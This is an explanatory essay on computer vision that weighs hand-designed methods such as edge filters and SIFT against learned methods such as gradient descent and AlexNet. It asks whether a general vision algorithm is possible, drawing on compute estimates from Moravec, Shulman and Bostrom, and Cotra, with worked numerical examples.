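# Learned and hand-designed vision, and whether a completely general vision algorithm is possible

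## What a vision algorithm has to do, and what "general" can mean

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to work out from images what is in front of the camera. In a hand-designed method, people specify the features the program measures or the steps it follows, while in a learned method, an algorithm sets the processing from data. A learning method that uses little or no knowledge specific to images is a general method. Hand-designed methods dominated the field until the deep learning revolution, which *Foundations of Computer Vision* (Torralba, Isola and Freeman, 2024) dates to 2012. Since then, learning has replaced most of the hand-written steps. Researchers still dispute whether it can replace all of them and whether one algorithm could learn to see anything, and part of the dispute is over what "general" means.

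### From a grid of numbers to a scene

A camera produces a grid of pixels. In a greyscale image, each pixel is a number that records how much light arrived from one direction. In a colour image, each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a size vision researchers often use, contains 150,528 numbers. A video is a sequence of such grids. None of the numbers marks where one object ends and the next begins.

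A vision program's required output is harder to define than its input. David Marr's *Vision* (1982) starts from the ordinary person's answer, which Marr also found in Aristotle, that to see is "to know what is where by looking". For a cyclist at a junction, that includes knowing what objects are there (a van, a kerb), how the road slopes, how far away the van is and which way it is moving.

Marr listed four things that together determine a pixel's brightness: the shape of the visible surfaces, how much light they reflect, the lighting, and the viewpoint. The brightness of a matte surface is roughly the light falling on it multiplied by the fraction it reflects. White paper that reflects 80% of 25 units of light has a brightness of 20, and so does grey card that reflects 20% of 100 units. A program given only that brightness cannot tell paper in shade from card in sunlight. Distance is ambiguous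 too, since a toy car close to the lens can fill exactly the same pixels as a real one down the road.

Poggio and Torre (1984), in *Ill-Posed Problems and Regularization Analysis in Early Vision*, described early vision as inverse optics. Ordinary optics goes from objects to their images, and vision has to recover the objects from the images. Mathematicians call a problem like this ill-posed. *Ill-Posed Problems in Early Vision*, from the same line of research, explains that such a problem may have several solutions or none, and that a small error in the measured brightness can cause an extremely large error in the recovered scene.

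So the image alone does not determine the scene, and any method that reaches an answer adds an assumption. Land and McCann's theory of colour vision, which Marr discusses, assumes that lighting usually changes gradually across a scene, while reflectance changes sharply at the border of a surface. A program that filters out the gradual changes in brightness therefore keeps mostly the ones caused by surfaces. The assumption holds often enough to be useful, but it fails at the sharp edge of a shadow.

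The opposite problem is that one object can produce endlessly many images. Distance, position, lighting, viewing angle and background all alter the light that reaches the eye. According to *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human*, the chance that an object casts the identical image twice is close to zero. A small change in the world can change the numbers a lot. A striped shirt might give the row 9, 1, 9, 1. If its wearer moves by one stripe, every number changes and the row becomes 1, 9, 1, 9.

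### An edge filter, worked by hand

Hand-designed methods often begin with edges, the places where brightness changes abruptly, because the borders of objects tend to lie there. The simplest edge filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. *Image Derivatives*, a chapter of the textbook by Torralba and colleagues, uses this row of five pixels:

1, 1, 2, 2, 0

The four differences are:

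- 1 − 1 = 0
- 2 − 1 = 1
- 2 − 2 = 0
- 0 − 2 = −2

A zero means no change. The size of any other result gives the strength of the edge, and the sign shows whether the row gets brighter or darker. The program then needs a threshold for what counts as an edge. If the programmer sets it at 0.5 and ignores signs, the program reports two edges, one between the second and third pixels and one between the fourth and fifth. At 1.5, it reports only the second edge. The programmer has to choose the threshold from experience of what images look like, because the right one can't be worked out from the five numbers alone.

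In two dimensions the filter becomes a small grid of weights. The Sobel filter compares the column to the right of a pixel with the column to the left and counts the middle row double. If the three rows around a pixel all read 10, 10, 50, the right column gives 50 + 2 × 50 + 50 = 200 and the left column gives 10 + 2 × 10 + 10 = 40. The response is 160, which indicates a strong vertical edge. If the patch is turned on its side, so that the top two rows are all 10s and the bottom row is all 50s, each column gives 10 + 2 × 10 + 50 = 80 and the response is 0. A second filter, the first one rotated, detects that edge. The program applies each filter at every position of the image with the same weights, an operation called convolution.

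Subtracting neighbouring pixels goes wrong quickly on real photographs. Every pixel carries some random noise, and subtracting one noisy pixel from another doubles the variance of the noise, while the true difference between neighbours is mostly close to zero. The usual remedy is to blur the image as well, but somebody has to choose how much. *Image Derivatives* shows a zebra filtered at three widths. The narrowest filter highlights the stripes, and the widest brings out more of the animal's outline. Marr reported a worse difficulty, which is that brightness changes often don't reveal the edges that matter most for three-dimensional shape, and an edge that is plain at one point tends to fade out a little further along. He recalled that in the 1960s almost no one had realised machine vision was difficult, because people are so good at seeing.

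Marr's theory starts from steps like these and builds three descriptions in turn. The primal sketch records the brightness changes in the image and how they group into edges, blobs and boundaries. The system then uses this to derive the 2½-D sketch, which gives the orientation and rough depth of each visible surface relative to the viewer. Finally, the 3-D model describes an object's shape in coordinates centred on the object, so the description no longer depends on the viewpoint. For example, it gives the position of a cat's tail relative to its body rather than its position in the image.

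Later designers often skipped the reconstruction of surfaces and went straight from brightness differences to recognition. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) describes SIFT, the Scale Invariant Feature Transform, which finds distinctive points in an image, about 2,000 in a typical picture of 500 by 500 pixels. Around each point, it computes the direction and strength of the brightness change at 16 by 16 positions. It groups these positions into a 4-by-4 array of squares and adds up the strengths in eight directions within each square, which gives a descriptor of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. SIFT measures directions relative to the dominant one at that point, so rotating the picture barely changes the descriptor. To recognise an object, the program compares the descriptors with those stored from pictures of known objects and looks for at least three matches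 that agree on the object and its pose. Lowe chose many of the settings by experiment; the 4-by-4 array with eight directions did best in his matching tests, and larger descriptors could do worse. Even hand-designed vision therefore relied partly on data, though a person decided which settings to tune.

### Learning the weights instead

Each unit in a neural network multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. The five-pixel edge filter is a unit of this kind, with weights −1 and 1 but without the fixed function. Training finds the weights from examples.

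For example, a single unit with two inputs might start with both weights at 0. The first example is the pixel pair 1, 2 with the wanted answer 1. The output is 0, so the error is 1. The training procedure adds to each weight one tenth of the error times that weight's input, which makes the weights 0.1 and 0.2. The second example is the pair 2, 0 with the wanted answer −2. The output is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.2, so the error is −2.2, and the weights move to −0.34 and 0.2. If the procedure keeps alternating between the two examples, the weights settle at −1 and 1. The unit has then learned the edge filter from examples, without anyone setting its weights by hand.

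People training a large network usually supply the wanted answers only for its last layer ("van" or "no van") and don't specify what the early layers should measure. The training procedure works backwards through the layers to compute how to change each weight, of which there may be millions.

With only the first of those two examples, the weights −1 and 1 would fit, but so would 1 and 0, or 0 and 0.5. The procedure, started from 0, settles on 0.2 and 0.4 because of its starting point and update rule. A learner's inductive bias is whatever determines which rule it arrives at when several fit the data equally well. Given the pair 2, 0, this unit would output 0.4 where the edge filter gives −2, so the bias matters for exactly those cases that the training examples don't determine.

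A network's architecture is another source of inductive bias. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every value from the previous layer. A layer of 1,000 such units on the 150,528-number image has about 150 million weights, and its layout does not distinguish neighbouring pixels from distant ones. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would therefore make the problem no harder or easier for a fully connected network.

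A convolutional layer applies small filters at every position, as the Sobel method does, but its weights are learned in training. Sixty-four filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, need only 64 × 27 = 1,728 weights. The number is this small because the design relies on two assumptions, that a network should combine nearby pixels before distant ones (locality) and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. Shifting the image shifts the layer's output by the same amount, except for effects at the borders. This property is called equivariance.

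A transformer treats its input as a set of pieces and learns which pieces should exchange information. For images the pieces are usually square patches, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 pieces. Grouping neighbouring pixels into patches uses a little knowledge about images, but any patch can exchange information with any other from the first layer on.

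Labels are expensive, and self-supervised learning avoids them by using a training task whose answers come from the data itself, though a person still chooses the task. For example, the program can hide part of an image, have the network predict the hidden part, and compare the prediction with the original pixels.

Researchers measure computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on real numbers. The fully connected layer above needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 300 million FLOP per image. The convolutional layer reuses its 1,728 weights at 50,176 positions, which takes about 173 million FLOP, so a layer with very few weights can still need a lot of computation. Training takes roughly three times as many FLOP for every image on every pass through the data, because computing the corrections takes about twice as many as computing the output.

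### Four grades of generality

How general a method is depends on the range of problems one has in mind. There are at least four grades.

1. One visual task, such as reading bar codes. Animals offer examples of vision not far above this. By Marr's account a housefly steers with about five fast, inflexible visual systems, and the one that tracks other flies will sometimes send it after a falling leaf or a distant elephant.
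2. Any visual task on natural images. Kreiman, in *Toward a World with Intelligent Machines That Can Interpret the Visual World*, proposes a test of this kind: people may ask any question about any image, and the machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a human's. A perfect detector of one friend's face fails, and so does a program that labels every pixel with the object it belongs to, because neither can answer whether the friend looks happy. The test admits cartoons and paintings too, so "natural" has to stretch to cover pictures that people make.
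3. Any natural sensory data, whatever its layout. The same method would have to learn from sound, from touch, and from photographs with their pixels shuffled by one fixed scheme, without being given a map of which inputs are neighbours. The data still come from the physical world and share its regularities.
4. Any input-output rule on any kind of input, with no assumption about which rules are likely. The rule might be a table of answers that somebody filled in by tossing a coin. Only an algorithm of this grade is completely general, and it is the grade that the no-free-lunch theorem concerns.

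The grades describe learning methods, which people may train afresh for each task. Kreiman's test is stricter because it requires a single trained network to handle every task. A method might be able to learn a task in principle and still need more examples or more FLOP than anyone will ever have, so claims about generality mean little without some statement of how much data and compute the method needs.

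Much of the disagreement about general vision comes from people meaning different grades of generality. One method may be able to learn to classify, outline and describe the contents of photographs, even if no algorithm can learn everything. These claims can both be true because the first covers visual tasks on natural images, while the second covers arbitrary rules on arbitrary inputs.

The debate has three main positions. The first is that vision requires intelligent design, and that vision without it would take an impossible amount of computation. The second is that general learning methods suffice, given enough data and a feasible amount of computation. The third is that no vision algorithm can be completely general, however much data and computation it has.

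## The argument that vision needs either intelligent design or prohibitive computation

Anyone who holds that people must design machine vision has to explain why a machine couldn't find suitable processing for itself. The usual explanation is cost, and in numbered steps the argument runs:

1. Useful visual processing is complex.
2. That complexity comes either from a designer who understands it or from a search through possible ways of processing images.
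3. A search without such understanding costs more computation than anyone has.
4. So useful machine vision needs a designer who understands visual processing.

No single work seems to make the argument in this form. It is reconstructed from an early theory of general AI, an opinion paper on neural networks in vision, and several estimates of how much computation searches, evolution and brains perform. Not all of their authors would accept the conclusion.

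The closest match to this argument may be a passage in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (Franz, 2015), which describes a choice facing anyone who designs a learning algorithm. An algorithm with a strong inductive bias towards one narrow class of data learns efficiently but breaks down on other kinds of data. One that can handle broad classes of data runs into the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of values in each example. With only ten levels of brightness, a row of three pixels can show 1,000 patterns, and a three-by-three patch can show a billion.

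### Where a sense gets its complexity

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divides a mind into five levels: code (or neurons), sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A sensory modality is the whole system behind a sense such as sight. According to the paper, a modality's complexity in humans comes from the genes and from exposure to constant features of the environment. The genes specify an initial tiling pattern of neurons and an algorithm by which the neurons wire themselves up. In an AI, the programmers know the corresponding complexity in advance and specify it directly.

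Yudkowsky's claim about design concerns the machinery that prepares an image for learning, and he doesn't want programmers to specify everything. The human visual cortex has built-in machinery for edges, shading, motion and the differences between the two eyes' views, but none for butterflies. People learn what butterflies look like by seeing them, and Yudkowsky expects a hand-written butterfly detector to be worse than a learned one, even if its programmer understands the problem well.

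That machinery is built in because it suits only a particular kind of world. According to Yudkowsky, the rods and cones, the cells that detect light, are the only part of human vision that would work on every possible grid of pixels. The next layer of the retina compares the centre of a small patch with its surroundings. This compresses the image when neighbouring points mostly look alike, as in a view of a wall or a field, but not when the image is random static.

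Yudkowsky takes a more surprising case, colour vision, from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who asked why humans have three kinds of cone. The way natural surfaces reflect the spectrum varies along about five to seven independent dimensions, so three kinds of cone are too few to tell all surfaces apart. But an analysis of 622 measurements of natural light, taken at many times of day and in varied weather, found that the lighting varies along only three: light to dark, yellow to blue, and red to green. Three kinds of cone are just enough to correct for the lighting, so that a fruit seems the same colour at noon and at sunset. Someone designing a colour sense by hand would need to know this about daylight or discover it by chance.

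Good design can also greatly reduce the computation that vision needs. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of the visual field. According to one estimate that Yudkowsky cites, a visual cortex with maximum sharpness everywhere would need 10,000 times as many cells. But the human design complicates later processing, because the brain's internal map of an object changes completely as the object moves from the centre to the edge. Yudkowsky thought human programmers would find such a map very hard to work with, and recommended the simpler but wasteful design with uniform sharpness for early AI systems.

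This is good evidence that biological vision contains a lot of well-fitted machinery, but weaker evidence that programmers have to supply the equivalent. Yudkowsky defines this level of an AI partly as something programmers specify, which settles part of the question by definition. Elsewhere in the paper, he makes the milder claim that the senses are among the "best candidates" for direct coding. He wrote ten years before learned networks took over computer vision, and he gave no estimate of how much code a programmer would have to write.

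### Too many images to cover

Yuille and Liu wrote *Deep Nets* (2018) after that change, when neural networks already beat almost every alternative on the standard tests. They admired the results and defended the networks against critics, some of whom said networks could not do things that a network had already done. But they suspected that the networks of the time would face a combinatorial explosion as vision researchers took on more complex tasks.

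Suppose a room has ten places for objects and each place can hold any of 100 things. There are 100^10, or 10^20, possible arrangements, even if the lighting and camera position stay fixed. A billion photographs could show at most one in every 100 billion of them. Yuille and Liu argue that the set of real-world images is infinitely large, so any dataset, however big, will struggle to represent it. Rare cases are the most likely to be missing, and they may matter most. For example, datasets for self-driving cars almost never contain babies sitting in the road.

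They also report a test of Faster-RCNN, an object-detection network, on a computer-generated sofa. With the camera 30 degrees above the sofa, the network's average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, was 1.0. With the camera raised to 60 degrees at the same position around the sofa, the score was 0.1. Yuille and Liu tentatively attribute the drop to training photographs that favoured certain viewpoints. They conclude that such networks interpolate well between their training images but perform badly far beyond them.

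That result comes from one detector of the 2010s, and Yuille and Liu say only that networks "may" fail on the combinatorial explosion. The explosion is also a problem for hand-designed methods. A method can avoid it by separating an image into parts that vary independently. A program that treats objects and places separately could see all 100 objects in all ten places with 1,000 examples, and would then have some chance of handling the other rooms.

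In Yudkowsky's parallel example from arithmetic, a table listing the sum of every pair of 32-bit numbers needs about 18 billion billion entries, but a small circuit can add the numbers bit by bit without a table. Yuille and Liu thought networks would ultimately have to "factorize" visual properties in a similar way, and called it an open issue whether they could learn to. The combinatorial explosion is therefore a strong reason to think vision needs this sort of structure. Whether a person has to design that structure depends on how much computation it would take to find it by searching.

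### The price of a blind search

Levin search, named after the mathematician Leonid Levin, uses almost no understanding of the problem it solves. It tries every possible program, favouring short ones, until one produces the required output. Some programs never stop running, so the search divides its time among them all, giving a program of *n* bits a share of about 1 in 2^n. If the right program is *n* bits long and takes *t* steps to run, the search finds it after roughly *t* × 2^n steps.

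A program of 1,000 bits is as long as 125 characters of plain text. There are 2^1000, or about 10^301, strings of that length. If the right one needs a million steps to run, the search takes about 10^307 steps, and each extra bit doubles the work. A computer that could test one candidate per operation would get through the programs of up to about 136 bits, or 17 characters, in 10^41 operations. Lowe's SIFT, which is only one stage of a recognition system, takes far more than 17 characters to write down.

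Universal induction, a still more ambitious method, predicts what comes next in a sequence by weighing every program that could have produced the sequence so far. A program of *n* bits gets a weight of 1/2^n, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The method is attractive because Ray Solomonoff, who devised it, proved that its predictions become correct in the long run for any sequence that a program can generate, a result Franz summarises. A video is a sequence of numbers, so the theorem would cover any video that followed computable rules, even though the method includes nothing specific to images.

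No computer can carry out the method exactly, however long it runs, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will finish. Marcus Hutter and colleagues built an approximation that learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being programmed specifically for any of them. It considers only explanations in which the next bit depends on a limited number of preceding bits. Franz doubts that the approximation extends much further, because of the curse of dimensionality. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 1.2 million bits at eight bits per number, so a method that compared each frame with the one before would have to look back more than a million bits.

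These results strongly support the claim about computation if "search" means a search of this kind. Franz accepts that enumerating programs quickly becomes intractable and wants to use it only to produce small test problems.

### What evolution spent

Evolution is a search that produced vision without a designer who understood eyes. Yudkowsky notes the view that eyes evolved separately in many species, perhaps each time from one light-sensitive spot on the skin. These separate origins help answer an objection to all arguments from evolution. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, even if this takes extraordinary luck and happens almost nowhere else. But humans would still exist to ask the question if eyes had evolved only in their own line of descent, so the many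 separate origins suggest that eyes didn't need the same kind of luck.

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the evolution of human intelligence in a year. They start with 10^19 insects alive at once and give each one 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has, which makes 10^24 neurons. They multiply by ten to include all other animals. Simulating a neuron with a very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per simulated second, so simulating all 10^25 neurons in real time takes 10^28 FLOP per second. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year takes a billion times as much, or 10^37 FLOP per second.

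Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second because neuron models differ so much in detail. (The inputs they list seem to give 10^34 at the low end, so their lower bound may be a little too low.) The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16. Computers were then taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, a century adds a factor of roughly 10^15, which isn't quite enough to reach the bottom of the range.

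*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses evolution as one of six ways to estimate the computation needed to train an AI that transforms the economy. Ahuja and Schmidt, who reviewed this part of the report in 2023, explain that it estimates the computation done by all animals throughout evolution. People usually quote its total as about 10^41 FLOP. Published estimates for the largest AI training runs of 2025 are around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so repeating evolution would take about as much computation as 200 trillion such runs.

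The estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers everything that led to human intelligence, so it shouldn't be read as the amount of computation needed for vision. It counts all animals' neural activity, whether or not the activity had anything to do with seeing. Natural selection also wasn't directed at producing intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list ways in which it was wasteful from an engineer's point of view. For instance, mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, and much of selection's power went into contests between parasites and immune systems.

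They say avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. Starting from 10^37 FLOP per second, saving 5 orders leaves 10^32, which is hopeless, while saving 25 leaves 10^12, less than a thousandth of what the 2012 supercomputer could do. The calculation also leaves out the bodies and surroundings that a simulation might need, which would add to the computation. Given this uncertainty, the evolution estimates can't establish that an undesigned search for vision is out of reach, though they do make a literal replay of evolution look hopeless for a long time to come.

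Cotra doesn't treat evolution as the most likely guide either. She gives most weight to estimates based on the brain's computation and the observed behaviour of neural networks in training, and the medians of these estimates lie between about 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. They are also estimates for a transformative AI, not for a visual system. But they are between a thousand and ten billion times lower than 10^41 because they assume that the system learns as neural networks do.

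What counts as prohibitive also changes over time. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 comparison by John Crox, which found that Cotra had underestimated how fast effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would grow.

### What it costs to run a visual system

Finding a visual system takes computation beyond what is needed to run one, and at one time even running one seemed out of reach. In the early 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec worked on simple stereo vision with computers that executed about a million instructions per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that the machine was far too slow to do this in real time. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theory, jokingly putting the shortfall at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

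Moravec looked for a number, and found one in the retina. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, gives the calculation:

- The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each reports on one patch of the image, signalling a difference in light over space or time, so each image yields a million edge and motion detections.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. One image therefore takes 100 million instructions.
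- The retina processes about ten images per second, which makes a billion instructions per second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all of it works about as hard, matching it takes 100,000 billion, or 10^14, instructions per second.

Moravec's early computer would have needed nearly 17 minutes to do what a retina does in one second. The last step of the calculation, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is by far the least certain. Moravec's first estimate for the whole brain, based on switching operations, was 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He then scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

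Vision alone requires less computation than the whole brain. Moravec's figures imply about 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, he estimates that the visual cortex has ten billion neurons, so at the same rate it needs about 10^13 instructions per second. The supercomputer that Shulman and Bostrom mention could do 1,000 times as much in 2012, if an instruction counts as roughly one FLOP. Computing power is therefore no longer a serious obstacle to running a visual system, unless Moravec's estimate is far too low.

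But the estimate, which uses a hundred instructions per detection, assumes that somebody has already written an efficient edge detector. A search for that program has to run every candidate it tries. At 10^13 operations per second, testing one candidate for a day takes about 9 × 10^17 operations, so the computation in a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run would be enough for around 600 million tests. If the search were blind, that would settle 29 yes-or-no choices about the design.

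### Between blind search and full specification

The finished visual system is complex. Researchers have identified more than 30 separate visual areas in the macaque monkey, and Yudkowsky lists five specialised kinds of detector in the last layer of the retina alone. That is not enough to support the argument, because a designer or a search only has to supply the starting specification, which may be far simpler than the system that grows out of it. Yudkowsky himself describes such a specification in the human case, a tiling pattern plus a self-wiring algorithm, and the human genome is much too small to list the brain's connections one by one.

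A designer and a search are also probably not the only sources of complexity. The environment is another. In Yudkowsky's account, unvarying features of the world help to wire up the senses, and experience supplies the concepts. One could answer that learning from experience is itself a search through possible settings of a brain or a network. That seems fair, but then the argument requires that learning also take prohibitive computation, and the enormous figure for Levin search comes from a method that doesn't use its failures to guide later attempts.

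Guidance greatly reduces the number of tries a search needs. Suppose the right 1,000-bit program consists of 50 stages of 20 bits, and that each stage improves the results as soon as it is correct, before the later stages exist. A search can then find one stage in at most 2^20 tries, or about a million, and all 50 in about 52 million, instead of 10^301. The program is the same length in both cases, and neither search uses any knowledge of vision. The guided search is faster only because a partly correct program scores better than a wrong one.

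Yudkowsky describes the evolution of vision in much these terms, though real visual problems may not divide so neatly. Each layer of feature detectors uses the output of the layer below, and would be too complex to evolve all at once without it. Once the lower layer exists, the next can evolve in one step or a short series of steps. He also grants that neural networks and evolutionary programs can be trained on any problem where improvement is gradual enough for the available computing power. Gradient descent, which uses the error to work out how to change each weight, relies on such gradual improvement.

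The count of 10^301 also rests on the assumption that exactly one program will work. If 2^980 of the 2^1000 candidates worked well enough, a blind search would need only about a million tries on average. Nobody knows the proportion for vision, and it depends on how one encodes the programs. But the number of candidates alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to find a good one.

Moravec's essay also describes a range of options, while the argument allows only two. One could copy the brain neuron by neuron, which would need a lot of computation but no understanding of how edge detection works. One could write efficient programs for jobs that a few hundred neurons do together, as in the retina estimate. Or one could write a very abstract program that needs little computation, though in the continuation on Edge he warns that devising it might be "superhumanly difficult". Understanding and computation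 substitute for each other, as the argument says, but they do so gradually, so a project can use some of each.

The claim about prohibitive computation therefore depends on there being no useful method between blind search and full specification. If a method can use feedback on its progress and needs little built-in knowledge of images, the hopelessness of blind search doesn't show that people must design vision. The rest of the dispute is largely about whether such a method exists for vision and how little built-in knowledge it needs.

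### The reply that a successful learner already contains design

A defender of the argument can accept all this and say that the middle ground is still a form of design. When a learner does well on images, people have chosen its architecture, training data, task and settings, often after many failures. Franz quotes a remark by the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg that most of the final algorithm's intelligence lies in the programmer's tuning, and complains that narrow and broad methods both need such tuning.

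Franz's own proposal is open to the same reply. He wants an inductive bias that changes as data arrive. Given the numbers 1, 3, 1, 3, the learner would start with the small set of rules in which two numbers alternate. When 2, 4, 2, 4 follows, it would expand the set to include blocks of alternating numbers, and it would keep expanding the set in directions the data suggest. The defender will ask who wrote the procedure for expanding the set. Franz admits that the details are far from clear.

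Some arithmetic supports the reply. Each correct yes-or-no choice that a person makes in advance halves the work of a blind search, so 100 such choices reduce it by a factor of about 10^30. A modest amount of design, which nobody thinks of as design, could therefore eliminate most of the search.

However, the argument was about a designer who understands visual processing. A programmer who makes the weight changes smaller because training is unstable has tuned the learner, but needn't know anything about edges, shadows or daylight. If every such choice counts as design, the conclusion is only that people build learning algorithms, which nobody denies. The argument would then apply no more to vision than to programs that learn chess or translation.

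If only knowledge of images counts, the reply becomes testable. Researchers can take a successful learner and remove the knowledge piece by piece: the preference for combining nearby pixels, the use of the same weights at every position, the cropping and recolouring of training images, and the labels. The defender should expect the learner to fail at some point, or to need more data and computation than anyone can provide. An advocate of general methods should expect the extra data and computation to remain practical.

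## The case for learning vision with general methods

People who expect learning to suffice often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short blog post by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton claimed that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that make use of computation win in the long run, and by a wide margin. The lesson is bitter because the losing methods are the ones researchers built from their own understanding of the problem.

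### Sutton's argument

The argument has a historical premise and a causal one. The historical premise is that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs. This helps at first, but then it stops helping, and an approach with less built-in knowledge and more computation overtakes theirs. In 1997, a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while most computer-chess researchers were working on methods that used human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton sees the same pattern in vision, where researchers have discarded earlier methods based on edges or SIFT features.

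The argument depends on computation getting exponentially cheaper and on built-in knowledge not improving with more computation. During a project of a few years, the available computation hardly changes, so adding knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. But if the price of computation halves every two years, the same money buys about 1,000 times as much after 20 years. A hand-written edge filter would then find the same edges about 1,000 times faster, while a learning system could use the extra computation for a larger network or more examples. Sutton adds that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

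He concludes that people should build in only "meta-methods", which are methods for discovering things, and leave out simple ideas about space, objects and symmetries. But his own example from vision keeps some of these ideas. He says that modern networks use only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", meaning that some changes to the input leave the output the same. Convolution is a simple idea about space, and it builds in a symmetry because it treats every position alike. The history of vision up to 2019 therefore supports the claim that building in less knowledge of images worked better than building in more, but it doesn't show that building in none would work better still.

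### Following the slope of the error

More computation helps a blind search only a little. A computer 1,000 times as fast lets Levin search reach programs only ten bits longer. Sutton's argument depends on a method that gets much more out of the same computation. In modern vision, that method is gradient descent.

A network's error on a training example depends on all its weights. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each measuring how fast the error changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

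A model with two layers, each with one weight, is enough to show an update. The first layer multiplies the input by *a*, and the second multiplies the result by *b*. Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5, the input is 2 and the target output is 3.

- The first layer gives 2 × 1 = 2 and the second gives 2 × 0.5 = 1. The output is 2 too low, so the squared error is 4.
- The slope of the squared error with respect to the output is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. Raising the output slightly lowers the squared error by about four times as much.
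- Since *b* multiplies a 2, its slope is −4 × 2 = −8.
- A change in *a* passes through the input, 2, and then through *b*, 0.5. Its slope is −4 × 2 × 0.5 = −4.
- With a step size of 0.05, *b* rises by 0.4 to 0.9, and *a* rises by 0.2 to 1.2.

The output is now 2 × 1.2 × 0.9 = 2.16, and the squared error has fallen from 4 to about 0.71.

The calculation for *a* reused the −4 from the output and passed it back through *b*. In a network of any size, this backward pass is called backpropagation. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues popularized the idea but didn't discover it. Backpropagation finds all the slopes with about as much computation as running the network twice. One could also find them by changing each weight slightly and running the network again, but a network with 60 million weights would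 need 60 million runs for every update.

The slopes are reliable only close to the current weights. With a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.05, *a* would jump to 3 and *b* to 4.5, and the output would be 27. If both weights started at 0, both slopes would be 0, so the weights would never change, even though weights of 1 and 1.5 would give exactly the right answer. People therefore start training from random weights and choose the step size partly by trial and error. They have no general guarantee of reaching the best weights.

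But the calculation would be the same whether the 2 was a difference in brightness or a reading from a microphone. Gradient descent relies on gradual improvement. This is rare in ordinary code, where one wrong character can break the whole program, but a network's error usually changes gradually with its weights. Gradient descent could therefore be a middle option between blind search and full design, if it works on real images.

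### The ImageNet competition of 2012

In the early 2010s, most vision researchers expected general learning methods to fail at vision. A leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The winners of the 2012 ImageNet competition gave this account in a prologue they later added to their paper.

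The competition supplied 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per test image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the winning network, now usually called AlexNet. It had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. Its input was the raw pixel values minus their average over the training set.

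According to ImageNet's official results, the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, measured each image with four kinds of hand-designed feature, including SIFT, and trained classifiers on the measurements. In a separate task on telling dog breeds apart, a team from Jena looked for dogs' heads by searching for three circles arranged in a triangle, representing the eyes and nose. The team reported that this didn't work with dark fur or bad lighting.

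| Entry | Error with five guesses |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Five networks, averaged | 16.4% |
| Seven networks, two of them first trained on a larger set of 15 million images | 15.3% |
| Best system with hand-designed features (ISI) | 26.2% |

The 16.4% is probably the fairest figure to compare with ISI's, because the winning 15.3% relied on extra labelled images. The gap is still almost ten percentage points, while the best three teams with hand-designed features finished within one point of each other. ImageNet's later analysis found that the network beat ISI in nearly every category, so a few easy categories can't explain the difference. However, both systems learned how to turn features into category names, so the contest only compared learned features with hand-designed ones.

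The paper doesn't report how much computation training took, but its layer sizes allow an estimate. Processing one image takes about 0.72 billion multiplications and as many additions, or 1.4 billion FLOP. Training on an image takes three times as much, and the network went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times, so training one network took roughly 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Two graphics cards did this in five to six days. At the rate implied by Moravec's figures, a human visual cortex does as much computation in 13 hours. The estimate for all of evolution is about 2 × 10^23 times the computation used to train the network.

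Gradient descent set 60 million weights in about 840,000 updates, each based on 128 images. A blind search with that many tries could settle fewer than 20 yes-or-no choices.

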